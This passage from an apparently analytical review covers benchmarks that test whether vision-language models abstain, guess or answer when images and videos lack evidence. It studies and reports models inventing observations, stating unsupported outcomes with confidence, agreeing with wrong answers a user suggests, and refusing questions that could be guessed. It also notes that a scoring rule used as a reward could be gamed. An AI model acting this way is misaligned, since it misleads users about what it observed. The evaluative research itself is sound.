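In the backgammon position with the white piece six points away, Black misses 52.8% of the time. A forecaster who predicts a miss with a confidence of 0.528 has an expected score of 0.029. One who is certain of a miss has an expected score of 0.056, almost twice as high, even though that prediction is wrong nearly half the time. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the forecaster who gives 0.528 does better, with 0.249 against 0.472.

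When Chandu and colleagues compared versions of their models on the extraneous questions, the measure rose with accuracy and fell as ECE rose, as they wanted. It can work as a rough summary for models not trained to maximise it. But they also propose exploring it as a training reward, which looks unwise, because a model could increase its reward by becoming certain of every answer it rated more likely right than wrong.

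The measure is also limited for questions about the future. Only "I don't know" earns credit, so the score uses the model's confidence that abstaining was correct, not the probability it assigns to rain.

### What fine-tuning changed

Chandu and colleagues then trained Qwen-VL-Chat further on their own questions. Its accuracy on aleatoric questions rose from 63.4% to 81.4%, and its ECE on the "I don't know" items across all five classes fell from 0.79 to 0.31. Training on ordinary image questions instead left the ECE at 0.68, so most of the drop came from the new data.

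ECE can fall because a model becomes less overconfident or because it becomes surer of answers that were already right, and the second seems to explain part of the drop here. When asked whether the dog would jump up and bark, the original model replied that this was not clear from the image, with a confidence of 0.18. After training, it replied "I don't know" with a confidence of 0.50. The second reply scores better, although both abstain and the first is more informative because it tells the user that the image doesn't show enough to answer. Chandu and colleagues describe the result as a model that can express "I don't know" more confidently.

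They also tried replacing every answer below a certain confidence with "I don't know", without changing the model. Accuracy on epistemic questions rose from 64.2% to 69.9%, but accuracy on aleatoric questions fell from 63.4% to 62.5%. They tuned the cut-off separately for each set of questions and tried values as high as 0.99 because the models were so often overconfident. The model's confidence therefore helped somewhat in identifying questions about missing details, but using it did not raise accuracy on questions about the future or questions with several possible answers.

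Training a model to abstain can make it worse at answering ordinary questions. On the standard test VQAv2, Qwen-VL-Chat's score fell from 73.0 to 69.8 after training on CertainlyUncertain alone. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell from 76.9 to 50.0 when it was trained on CertainlyUncertain instead of its usual instruction data. Mixing the two kinds of data prevented the loss in both models.

### A good guess marked as a mistake

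The main objection to the temporal class is that it treats all questions about the future as unanswerable, when many of them are guessable. The riders in the worked example are performing a routine, and the caption describes them as in perfect sync with their horses, so "probably not" is a better answer than "I don't know" to whether they will fall. In the rain example, the partner question establishes that the sculpture casts a shadow, so the sun was presumably out. That is weak evidence against rain in the next few minutes and little help in predicting the evening's weather. The cat is a harder case because, although most cats would get the sticker off, that is knowledge about cats rather than a clue in the photograph.

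How much this matters depends on how guesses are graded, and the preprint is inconsistent about that. Its main text lists a reasonable guess among the ways of saying "I don't know". But under the instructions for the grading model, "I am not sure, but I think the answer is blue" and "an apple, but I am not confident" count as answers. On an unanswerable question, both would score zero, the same as a flat assertion. Yet under the same instructions, a reply counts as an abstention if it first says it is impossible to tell a car's colour from the image and then lists common colours.

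Under these rules, "I'm not sure, but it will probably stay dry" counts as wrong and "It is impossible to tell, but days that start like this usually stay dry" counts as right, although both replies give the user the same forecast with about the same degree of doubt. Chandu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B as a judge of refusals, and it was right in 98 of 100 cases, but those cases came from the extraneous questions, where hedged forecasts would be rare.

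The label has some merit as a warning, since an unqualified answer that the plane will meet turbulence should be marked wrong, and answering too readily was the more common fault in 2024. But a model trained on 9,600 such labels learns to withhold forecasts it could have given, which raises its score on the test. Chandu and colleagues acknowledge that a best guess can be more suitable than either answering or abstaining, but leave this to future work.

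### Later tests with photographs

VAD-R, He and Chen's own benchmark, avoids some of the problems with the labels. They generated questions about unedited photographs and removed those whose wording revealed whether they were answerable. A second model then checked 4,066 supposedly unanswerable questions against the pictures, and only 926 passed. The questions concern details of the photographed scene, not what happens later, so they bear on unseen events only indirectly.

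Eleven models rarely abstained when they received only a photograph and a question. The eight open models abstained on 11.4% of the unanswerable questions on average, and the three closed models on 16.3%. When He and Chen instead asked the models whether each question was answerable, yes or no, the open models recognised 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and the closed models 94.9%. However, the closed models then also rejected almost a third of the answerable questions. Wang and Nalisnick (2025) likewise found in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* that models reject unclear pictures far more reliably when the prompt allows them to answer "unknown".

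The information needed to abstain may be present even when the model answers. He and Chen found a signal in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one 90% of the time, while the model was simply answering. Kim and colleagues got only 54% from the token probabilities of InstructBLIP, though the model, questions and method all differed. *VisionTrap* (2025), a test of unanswerable questions about images, reports that in preliminary trials the models' visible reasoning often identified a question as unanswerable before the models gave a confident wrong answer.

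A user who uploads a holiday photograph and asks "Will it rain?" also doesn't first ask whether the photograph can settle the question, so the same failure could occur with questions about the future. However, the word "will" indicates that the answer lies outside the picture, while a question about a hidden detail has no such cue. VAD-R cannot show how much this cue helps. It also has no separate category for "probably not", because it sorts every reply into answering or abstaining.

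## Simulated physics clips that end before the outcome

Nobody knows what happened after an ordinary photograph was taken, so the researcher has to argue that a question about it was unanswerable. *TRAPSBench* avoids part of this problem by using MuJoCo, a program that simulates how solid objects fall, roll and collide. The simulator computes how every scene ends, and the researchers can produce two versions of a scene that differ in a single respect, so that only the first gives enough information to answer the question. A model should answer when shown the first version and abstain when shown the second.

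### How the pairs work

The benchmark contains 1,404 such pairs. The answerable version is called the control and the unanswerable version the void.

| What makes the void unanswerable | Pairs |
|---|---|
| An opaque object hides the outcome | 202 |
| The clip is the full control from a hidden-outcome pair, but the question asks for a detail it cannot show | 202 |
| The clip stops before a chaotic process has finished | 500 |
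| The clip is the full control from a chaotic pair, but the question has a false premise | 500 |

A process is chaotic if a tiny difference at the start leads to a different end. The chaotic scenes consist of 200 with a seesaw, 200 with tumbling dice, 50 with plinko (a ball drops through rows of pegs into one of several buckets) and 50 with pachinko, a similar game with several balls.

In the seesaw scenes, a ball drops onto a plank that can tip towards a red bin on the left or a blue bin on the right. The question is "Where did the ball end up", and the options are the left bin, the right bin or somewhere else. The control clip shows where the ball ends up, while the void clip stops before then. Qwen3-VL Instruct, a large open model from Alibaba, answered for one void clip that the ball lands slightly to the right, which tilts the plank clockwise towards the right bin. When the question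 for the same scene was the ill-posed "What is the weight of the red color?", the model pointed out that a colour has no weight.

The seesaw question is worded as if the clip showed where the ball ended up. An unqualified "right bin" is therefore harder to excuse than it would be in reply to "Where will the ball go?", when the user would expect a guess. The results also apply less directly to users who knowingly ask for a prediction.

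The simulation is deterministic, like a coin in flight, but a video does not show the objects' positions and speeds precisely enough for a viewer to calculate the outcome.

Pramono and colleagues tested each model with three sets of instructions. The standard instructions tell the model that it is part of a robot, that its output directly informs control decisions, and that it should give a brief analysis and then a final answer. They don't mention abstaining, and they put more pressure on the model to answer than most chat users would. The guided instructions add that if the evidence is insufficient for a definite answer, the model should reply "I don't know" and not guess, so they forbid guessing as well as allow abstaining. The third set asks for the standard answer in a fixed data format.

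### The score

Three language models read each reply, without seeing the clip, and decide by majority whether the model abstained. The benchmark then calculates the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score (PECS):

PECS = accuracy × max(0, correct abstention − false abstention)

Accuracy is the share of controls that the model answers correctly. Correct abstention is the share of voids on which it abstains, and false abstention is the share of controls on which it abstains.

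A model that always answers scores zero, even if every control answer is right, because it never abstains on either version and the bracket is 0 − 0. A model that always abstains also scores zero, because its accuracy is zero and the bracket is 1 − 1. Abstaining at random doesn't help either, because the two abstention rates are equal.

The reported score is the average of four scores, one for each set of pairs. It therefore differs slightly from what a reader gets by multiplying the averaged figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash, under the standard instructions, had these results:

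| Set | Accuracy | Correct abstention | False abstention | PECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden outcome | 73.9% | 44.1% | 2.6% | 0.306 |
| Hidden-outcome scenes, ill-posed question | 76.6% | 40.8% | 2.5% | 0.293 |
| Chaotic, cut off | 53.3% | 42.7% | 1.0% | 0.222 |
| Chaotic scenes, ill-posed question | 49.7% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.347 |
| Average | 63.4% | 49.4% | 1.5% | 0.292 |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.634 × (0.494 − 0.015) = 0.304, not 0.292. The product is too high because the model abstained most often in the set where its accuracy was lowest.

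PECS is hard to game, but it combines two abilities: abstaining when the outcome isn't shown and reading the clips accurately. Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, abstained on 43% of voids and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 30%, yet Gemma has the lower score, 0.160 against 0.199, because it misread many more controls. The abstention rates are therefore more informative about unwarranted certainty than the score is.

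The accuracy figures also depend on whether a viewer can see the outcome in the controls. The simulator records which face of a die ended up on top, but the frames may not show it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on one dice control, its stated reason was that a second die had covered the first before it came to rest. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the models named the right colour in only 25.5% of the dice controls, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing among six colours. If the view was blocked in some of these controls, some of the "false" abstentions were warranted.

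### How often the models abstained

Pramono and colleagues tested sixteen models. The results for seven of them were:

| Model | Correct abstention, standard | PECS, standard | Correct abstention, guided | False abstention, guided | PECS, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 0.292 | 78% | 4.3% | 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 30% | 0.197 | 86% | 4.9% | 0.568 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 38% | 0.246 | 66% | 2.8% | 0.441 |
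| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 0.126 | 64% | 1.7% | 0.447 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3% | 0.018 | 34% | 0.9% | 0.224 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 0.160 | 76% | 25.6% | 0.215 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35% | 0.079 | 46% | 12.7% | 0.101 |

The best scores among the sixteen models were 0.292 without the hint and 0.568 with it. Without the hint, even the best model named an outcome for about half of the voids.

The hint's effect is the most direct evidence that some of these models can tell the two versions apart. On clips with a hidden outcome, the hint raised the share of voids on which Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning abstained from 21.9% to 88.9%, while its false abstentions rose only from 3.5% to 7.4%. The hint is the same sentence for every clip, so the model must have identified the voids itself. Gemma was much less selective and also abstained on a quarter of the controls.

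Clips that end before a chaotic outcome are closest to the question "What happens next?" In the original evaluation, GPT-5 Pro abstained on 0.4% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 6.5% and Gemma 4 E4B on 60%. Pramono and colleagues then reviewed the benchmark, made the chaotic questions more precise about time, restored the 50 plinko scenes and tested the models again. The rates were then 12.4%, 16.9% and 56.3%. The companies may also have updated their models in the months between the tests, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the corrections. GPT-5 Pro's rate rose thirtyfold, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but Gemma abstained far more often than the other two in both tests.

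Gemma's high abstention rate does not reflect general caution. It abstained on only 1.0% of the chaotic controls, so it clearly distinguished cut-off clips from complete ones, but it abstained on only 11.7% of voids with a hidden outcome. It also received 32 frames at two per second, while most of the large models received up to 25 at five per second, which may have made the early ending easier or harder to notice.

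Abstention also varied with the kind of scene. In the original evaluation, models abstained on 41.4% of voids in which two balls enter a tunnel and the question is which comes out first. They never abstained when asked whether a block slides off, and the guided instructions raised that rate only to 3.8%. Pramono and colleagues suggest that models abstain more readily when something visibly covers the event, and less readily when they have a strong expectation about the physics. But that expectation may rest on a visible clue, such as a gentle slope, which would make the question guessable rather than unanswerable.

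Pramono and colleagues also found that models typically abstained about four times as often on ill-posed questions as on clips with missing footage. Qwen3-VL Instruct abstained on 82.3% of the ill-posed questions about chaotic scenes and on 12.9% of the cut-off clips. They take this as a difference between language and vision. A simpler explanation is that these ill-posed questions are obvious nonsense, such as asking for the weight of a colour. The ill-posed questions about the hidden-outcome scenes have a subtler fault, asking for details that a video cannot show, and the gap for those scenes was much smaller. Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 17.6% of those questions and on 13.0% of the clips with a hidden outcome.

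### Hedged forecasts counted as failures

The judges are instructed to count a hedged reply as an answer if it still commits to an outcome, as in "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left". On a void, this reply scores the same as a flat "left". The abstention rates therefore show how often models declined to name an outcome, and the remaining replies include some hedged guesses that may have been warranted.

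Suppose a Plinko ball drops from the centre through four rows of pegs and is equally likely to bounce left or right at each row. It has a 6/16 (37.5%) chance of landing in the middle of the five buckets and a 1/16 chance of landing in each outermost one. *TRAPSBench* marks the overconfident answer "The middle bucket" as a failure, but it also marks "I can't be sure, but the middle bucket is the most likely" as a failure, even though that forecast is accurate.

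In a sample of 100 failures, two human annotators each found 13 replies that admitted the answer could not be determined and then gave one anyway. This suggests that most of the failures contained no such admission, but the sample doesn't show how many were flat assertions, because milder hedges such as "probably" were not counted separately.

Some errors may go the other way. The judges were told to count "neither" as abstaining when a question asks for a specific choice. But in the seesaw scenes, "somewhere else" is one of the options, so saying that the ball will enter neither bin is a definite prediction. When Qwen3-VL Instruct said this about a void, reasoning that nothing was pushing the ball either way, Pramono and colleagues presented the reply as correct hesitation. If the judges also counted such replies as abstentions, the abstention rate for seesaws is too high.

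A researcher could use the simulator to replace this yes-or-no grading with true odds. This would mean restarting each scene from the last frame a thousand times, shifting the objects by less than a pixel each time, and counting the outcomes. If the ball went right 900 times, "probably right" would be a good answer, and abstaining would ignore useful evidence. If it went right 340 times, the outcome would be as uncertain as the clip's label indicates. The fraction of runs in which the ball went right could then serve as p in the Brier score, as the 17 rolls in 36 did in backgammon.

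### Invented observations

Most of the failures included invented details as well as an unjustified guess. In one clip, an occluder completely hid an object's motion, and the question was whether the object reached a wall. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the object entered from the right after one second, touched the wall at 3.2 seconds and bounced back, though none of this was visible.

Pramono and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 classify about 100 such replies from each of six Gemini and Qwen models. Depending on the model, 87% to 99% of them contained at least one observation that the clip did not support, and 74% to 89% drew a conclusion that would not follow even if the observations were true. The classifier agreed with the human annotators on invented observations 97% of the time. These percentages describe only replies that had already failed, and the sample includes no GPT-5 model, although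 that family abstained least.

An invented observation is more misleading than a bare guess. A user can discount "the ball will go right" as a prediction, but if the model adds that the ball has just landed right of the centre, that detail looks like evidence from the clip.

The finding also complicates the paper's main claim that the models perceive the lack of evidence well enough and only fail to express it. If nearly every failed reply mentions something that wasn't in the clip, faulty perception remains a possible cause. Alternatively, the model may tend towards an answer from the start and write observations to fit it. The replies don't show which explanation is correct, because both would produce the same text.

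### Reasoning before answering

Step-by-step reasoning before answering helped one model and hurt another. Under the standard instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 49% of voids with reasoning and 34% without it. On one seesaw void, its answer without reasoning was that the ball rolled into the blue bin, while its answer with reasoning was that the ball wasn't visible in the frames. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL abstained less often than the non-reasoning version, on 29% of voids compared with 38%, and on 1.8% of cut-off chaotic clips compared with 11.6%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a smaller reasoning budget made almost no difference.

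The Gemini 2.5 Flash comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better than the Qwen comparison, because it uses a single model with reasoning on and off. The two Qwen models had different training, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference between them.

In 17% to 24% of the failures by models that reason, the reasoning expressed doubt but the final answer did not. The rate was highest for Qwen3-VL Think, at 24%, and Pramono and colleagues conclude that this model overrides its own doubt. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 20%, and with about 100 failures per model, a four-point difference could easily be chance. The samples also exclude every case in which doubt led the model to abstain. Measuring how often doubt changes the answer would require reading the reasoning behind those abstentions too. Pramono and colleagues suggest that some training rewards fluent, committed reasoning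 and does not penalise speculation, but they did not test this.

### Looking for the missing evidence in the hidden states

Pramono and colleagues also looked inside three open models for a sign that evidence was missing. They recorded the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B at all 37 layers and trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to distinguish controls from voids. They later repeated this with Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-Video-7B.

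When they trained and tested a probe on the same set, it separated the two versions perfectly, even at layer 1. This is only weak evidence that the model recognises missing information, because a wall or an early ending makes the clips look different, and a probe can detect that difference without using the question. He and Chen found an extreme example in TUBench, a benchmark in which researchers made some questions unanswerable by blanking out cells in a table. A probe that received the image but not the question reached more than 99% accuracy on one category.

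Pramono and colleagues therefore trained each probe on one set and tested it on another. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer, where 0.5 is chance:

| Trained on | Tested on | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | LLaVA-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden outcome | Chaotic, cut off | 0.757 | 0.868 | 0.695 |
| Chaotic, cut off | Hidden outcome | 0.882 | 0.715 | 0.640 |
| Hidden outcome | Chaotic scenes, ill-posed question | 0.913 | 0.909 | 0.962 |
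| Chaotic scenes, ill-posed question | Hidden outcome | 0.860 | 0.674 | 0.801 |
| Hidden-outcome scenes, ill-posed question | Chaotic, cut off | 0.645 | 0.863 | 0.603 |

A probe that had only learned to detect walls would not work on clips that stop early, so the first two rows rule out the simplest shortcut. The rows with ill-posed questions are stronger evidence because their control and void cases differ only in the question, whereas those in the other sets differ only in the video. A probe that works on both cannot rely on a cut-off clip alone or on strange wording alone.

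The probe could still be detecting something other than insufficient evidence. Both kinds of visual void leave out the outcome, but a missing outcome can be predictable, as when a clip stops just before a ball rolls off a table. Pramono and colleagues acknowledge that such a clip remains answerable, but their chaotic controls all show the outcome. The tests therefore cannot distinguish a probe that detects a missing ending from one that detects an ending that cannot be predicted from the clip. Clips of predictable scenes with the last second removed would separate the two, because a probe for missing endings should flag them and a probe for insufficient evidence should not.

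The scores are also somewhat too high. The probes never trained on labels from the target set, but Pramono and colleagues used those labels to choose the best of 37 layers for Qwen. Controls and voids differ so much in the hidden states that even an arbitrary direction may separate them at some layer. Two of Qwen's good results on hidden outcomes, including the 0.860 in the table, came from layer 2, after very little processing. A judgement about what the clip leaves open would more plausibly appear in a later layer. Some transfers failed altogether. In Qwen, a probe trained on ill-posed questions about the chaotic scenes scored 0.573 on ill-posed questions about the hidden-outcome scenes.

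A further test kept only the voids on which the model had named an outcome, each with its matching control. This was to check whether the probe detects a coming "I don't know" rather than the state of the evidence. Average scores for Qwen fell by no more than 0.03, but Qwen had rarely abstained on the visual voids, so the test removed few of them. Gemma had abstained more often, and its scores fell further, in one transfer from 0.885 to 0.579. The test also can't rule out that the probe detects whether a clip is cut off, because every remaining void is cut off and every control is complete.

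The photographs He and Chen used protect better against shortcuts, because probes given only the question or only the picture were right about 48% of the time, no better than chance. The signal He and Chen found in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-3B therefore makes it more plausible that VLMs represent whether a picture answers a question, but the test did not cover future events.

### Changing the hidden states

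A signal can be present in a model without affecting its replies. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the model's hidden states as it writes. An earlier study of text models, *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025), chose the direction that most increased the probability of the word "unanswerable". Pramono and colleagues instead subtracted the average hidden state for controls from the average for voids. They added this direction on controls to make the model abstain, and subtracted it on voids to make the model answer.

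With the guided instructions, this worked well in Qwen3-VL-8B. A direction from the clips with hidden outcomes raised abstention on chaotic controls from 18% to 90%, and subtracting it lowered abstention on chaotic voids from 76% to zero. The three models reacted differently depending on the instructions. Averaged over eight combinations of sets, abstention on controls changed as follows:

| Model | Standard instructions | Guided instructions |
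|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 1% | 11% → 54% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3% → 17% | 25% → 39% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 13% → 50% | 16% → 50% |

Pramono and colleagues interpret Qwen's result as a gate between the signal and the output, which the guided instructions open. They limit this claim to Qwen, since the gate is only partial in Gemma and absent in LLaVA. Even for Qwen, the result depends on the setup. In the steering experiment, the unsteered model abstained on 76% of 50 chaotic voids under the guided instructions. In a retest on the corrected benchmark, with a different frame count and numerical precision, it abstained on 7.8% of 500.

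They also report that directions from the hidden-outcome scenes carry over to other scenes, while those from the chaotic scenes mostly do not. On average, directions from the hidden-outcome scenes raised Qwen's abstention on controls to 75%, and those from the chaotic scenes raised it to 15%. Part of this gap comes from which clips they steered. On the chaotic controls, all three transferred directions produced at least 90% abstention, including one from the chaotic scenes' own ill-posed questions, and the direction from the chaotic cut-off clips themselves reached 70%. On the hidden-outcome controls, directions from the chaotic scenes reached at most 4%, and one from the hidden-outcome scenes' own ill-posed questions reached 48%. The choice of direction therefore matters on the hidden-outcome clips, but every direction worked on the chaotic clips, so almost any strong steering might make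 the model abstain there.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, guarded against this in three text models by comparing each direction with a random one that had the same side effect on unrelated text. They also found that, at least for truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that best detects a concept is not the one that best steers the model. The difference was less clear for the concept "unknown". This matters here because Pramono and colleagues used a trained classifier for detection and a difference of averages for steering. Their steering results show that a direction derived from voids can control abstention, but not that the signal their probes detected is what normally makes a model abstain. They acknowledge that the direction might represent a general hedging style, and that they have not traced how abstention arises without steering.

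They also added the direction only on controls, where abstaining is wrong, and did not use it to correct the failure itself on the voids that the model had answered. The text-only results suggest that correcting those answers would be harder. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown", abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the models' wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where a model kept giving the same wrong answer.

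## Everyday videos in which clues narrow the answer

Zhang and colleagues introduced the three evidence levels in ClueProbe, a benchmark of clips showing people at home and at work. Annotators decided what each clip leaves uncertain. Unlike *TRAPSBench*, ClueProbe gives credit for a hedged guess if something visible supports it.

### The clips and the questions

Half of the 598 clips come from Charades, a collection of scripted household scenes, and half from Ego4D, in which people wear a camera on their head while doing a task. The clips last 3 to 60 seconds and have no sound. Annotators wrote 1,721 questions about them, of which 661 are answerable, 429 guessable and 631 unanswerable. Two annotators who independently labelled 60 of the questions agreed on 57.

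For each guessable or unanswerable question, the annotators also recorded why the answer isn't visible. A spatial gap means the target is out of frame or behind something, as when only the neck of a musical instrument is in view. A perceptual gap means the target is in view but too small or blurred, like the print on a distant bucket. A temporal gap means the answer lies before or after the clip. The 303 questions with a temporal gap include the ones about the glue sticks and the boiling greens.

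Ego4D supplies 367 of the 429 guessable questions because the tools and materials around a half-finished task give clues to what is hidden or comes next. ClueProbe's evidence about guessing therefore comes mostly from first-person video, although Zhang and colleagues found the same overall pattern within each source.

### Two prompts and two judgments

Each model received every question under two prompts. The plain prompt is an instruction to rely only on the video and to "give a brief and direct answer". The other prompt gives three options: answer directly if the visible evidence is sufficient, state a guess with clear uncertainty if the evidence supports only a guess, or reply that the answer cannot be determined from the video.

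A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, judged the replies without seeing the video. It first classified each reply as a definite answer, a guess or a refusal, and then checked the content of answers and guesses. "A guitar" and "probably a guitar" have the same content but are different types, and only the second is fully correct for a guessable question. A reply that says the answer cannot be determined and then names a candidate counts as a guess, whereas the grading rules of CertainlyUncertain could treat it as an abstention. The judge agreed with a human on the type of 195 of 200 replies and on the content of 88 of 95.

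Content counts as correct here if the reply names the same kind of thing as the annotators' guess and fits the clue, whether or not the prediction came true. "Probably load the glue gun" earns full credit even if the wearer then went to answer the door. This is a sensible way to judge whether the evidence supports a guess, but it cannot show whether a model's guesses are calibrated.

### Definite answers by default

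Zhang and colleagues tested two proprietary models, GPT-6.1 Terra from OpenAI and Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google, and eight open ones:

| Model | Plain: definite answer to guessable | Plain: refused unanswerable | Options: hedged correctly on guessable | Options: refused guessable | Options: refused unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 92.8% | 47.9% | 49.8% | 19.6% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.4% | 39.4% | 24.3% | 34.8% | 86.2% |
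| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96.0% | 23.4% | 21.3% | 23.8% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 96.5% | 26.5% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.5% | 10.6% | 1.6% | 51.3% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 97.2% | 6.1% | 12.9% | 10.3% | 39.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 99.1% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 32.6% |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 100% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 19.5% | 63.7% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 100% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 59.7% | 87.8% |
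| LLaVA-Video-7B | 99.3% | 5.1% | 20.4% | 31.1% | 73.6% |

Under the plain prompt, every model gave a definite answer to at least 92.8% of the guessable questions, and none hedged correctly on more than 3.3%. On average, the models named something the clue supported for 76.8% of these questions, but they presented it as a guess for only 1.1%.

The prompt probably explains part of this, since asking for a brief and direct answer discourages hedging. An unhedged answer is also less misleading about the wearer's next step than about the instrument, because the first is clearly a forecast, while "a guitar" sounds like something the model saw. But neither point justifies definite answers to unanswerable questions, which the models gave in 48.5% to 97.1% of cases. When asked how long the wearer would boil the greens, six of the ten models gave a time, and their answers ranged from one to ten minutes.

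When Zhang and colleagues removed the video, the share of guessable questions answered with supported content fell from 76.8% to 47.6%, so the video clearly contributed. They also put a suggested answer into some answerable questions ("Is it an accordion?"). With the video, the eight models tested this way accepted correct suggestions 51 to 97 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the evidence but misjudge whether it is sufficient.

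This seems right on the whole, but 47.6% is high for models that saw nothing. The question alone can reveal much of the answer. For example, a person who takes glue sticks out of a bag will probably use a glue gun, whether or not one is lying on the floor. For such questions, a supported reply is poor evidence that the model noticed the clue.

### When the prompt offers a guess

With the three options, GPT-6.1 Terra hedged correctly on 49.8% of the guessable questions, far more than any other model. Qwen3-VL-8B and VideoLLaMA3-7B mostly used the added options to refuse. VideoLLaMA3-7B named something the clue supported on 76.1% of the guessable questions under the plain prompt, but on only 32.0% with the three options. InternVL3.5-8B hardly changed and still gave definite answers to 94.8% of the guessable questions.

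Across the ten models, those that refused more unanswerable questions also tended to refuse more guessable ones, with a correlation of 0.83. The prompt seems to have increased refusals in general more than it helped the models distinguish a partial clue from no clue.

When models hedged, they were more likely to be wrong. GPT-6.1 Terra's definite answers had correct content 92.3% of the time and its guesses 65.5%, counting any answer or guess on an unanswerable question as wrong. But some hedges depended on the form of the question instead of the evidence. Among the Ego4D questions that ask why something happened, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking guessed on 56.4% of the guessable ones and 54.1% of the unanswerable ones. One unanswerable question asks why a woman is standing by a stove with her arms crossed, which nothing in the silent clip explains. GPT-6.1 Terra distinguished the two kinds better, guessing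 on 68.4% of the guessable questions and 33.3% of the unanswerable ones.

### Times outside the clip

The kind of gap made a large difference to how often models refused. These are the results with the three options offered:

| Model | Unanswerable, spatial: refused | Unanswerable, perceptual: refused | Unanswerable, temporal: refused | Guessable, temporal: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 84.1% | 65.3% | 85.3% | 26.4% |
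| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.9% | 75.5% | 91.8% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.8% | 74.1% | 79.8% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 78.4% | 81.3% | 64.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.5% | 89.8% | 77.3% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 35.9% | 59.1% | 17.9% | 5.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24.7% | 56.0% | 13.6% | 0.7% |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 67.7% | 74.5% | 42.9% | 18.6% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 86.9% | 92.6% | 82.8% | 66.4% |
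| LLaVA-Video-7B | 75.8% | 82.9% | 57.8% | 28.6% |

Of the eight open models, all but Qwen3-VL-32B refused unanswerable questions least often when the answer lay before or after the clip. The two proprietary models refused these temporal questions about as often as spatial ones.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the frames show that something is missing. A blurred label or a blocked view is visible, but nothing in a frame marks what happened before the recording started or after it stopped. This explanation fits the results on the physics clips, where models abstained more readily when something visibly covered the event. It doesn't explain why the proprietary models do better. They may keep better track of where a clip begins and ends.

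A model that notices the answer lies outside the clip must also recognize when clues allow a good guess. Gemini 3.8 Flash refused 91.8% of the unanswerable temporal questions, but it also refused 56.5% of the guessable ones. GPT-6.1 Terra did better on the guessable temporal questions, refusing 26.4% and hedging correctly on 42.9%.

The question about the glue sticks shows how hard it can be to say which events count as future. The ten models answered it under both prompts, giving 19 definite answers, one refusal and no guesses. The refusal, from Gemini 3.8 Flash, describes the clip as ending after the wearer puts the glue sticks on the floor. Four of the replies from Qwen models name this same step. If Gemini's description is accurate, those four replies report something visible in the clip instead of predicting, and the question is partly at fault because it asks what the wearer will do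 after taking the sticks out of the bag.

Another test used originally answerable questions that Zhang and colleagues had rewritten to be about something outside the clip, usually a time before or after it. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "on the couch" when asked where a musician puts the instrument after finishing the piece. The three open models tested each refused at most 5.6% of these questions under the plain prompt, but refused 26.9%, 74.5% and 81.5% when given the options.

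### Blank, swapped and missing videos

If a model's answers depend on the evidence, it should refuse to answer when the evidence is removed. Zhang and colleagues replaced the videos for 200 answerable questions with ten seconds of black screen. For nearly all of these questions, they also tried an unrelated clip.

Under the plain prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra refused 73.0% of questions about black clips and 58.9% of questions about unrelated clips. Gemini 3.8 Flash refused 43.0% and 66.8%, respectively. The three open models refused at most 2.5% of questions about black clips and 20.3% of those about unrelated clips. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered that the wearer was playing a guitar whether it received the right clip, a black clip, an unrelated clip or no clip. With the three options offered, the five models refused 55.1% to 100% of questions about black clips and 30.6% to 95.9% of those about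 unrelated clips.

Under the plain prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra refused 47.9% of the unanswerable questions when it had the video, but only 5.2% when it had none. Its refusals thus seem to depend on having a video to inspect and not finding the answer there. Eight of the ten models refused at most 15.8% of these questions without a video.

Black clips also make models look more cautious than they are in ordinary use. In the same experiment, when given the original videos, GPT-6.1 Terra refused only 40.0% of a sample of unanswerable questions and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 27.0%. Unlike a black screen, a normal kitchen scene gives no sign that the answer is missing.

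The wording of a question also mattered, but only when it suggested an answer. Telling the models that the video clearly showed the answer did not make them refuse less under the plain prompt. When an unanswerable question suggested a wrong answer, the three open models adopted it in 19.0% to 73.0% of cases, compared with 6.1% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.0% for Gemini. An open model asked "He's going to glue it, isn't he?" may therefore agree because the user suggested it.

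### How much the type of reply reveals

A user who cannot check the video might still learn something from whether the model answers, guesses or refuses. To measure how much, Zhang and colleagues define evidence sensitivity:

evidence sensitivity = 100 × I(L;R) / H(L)

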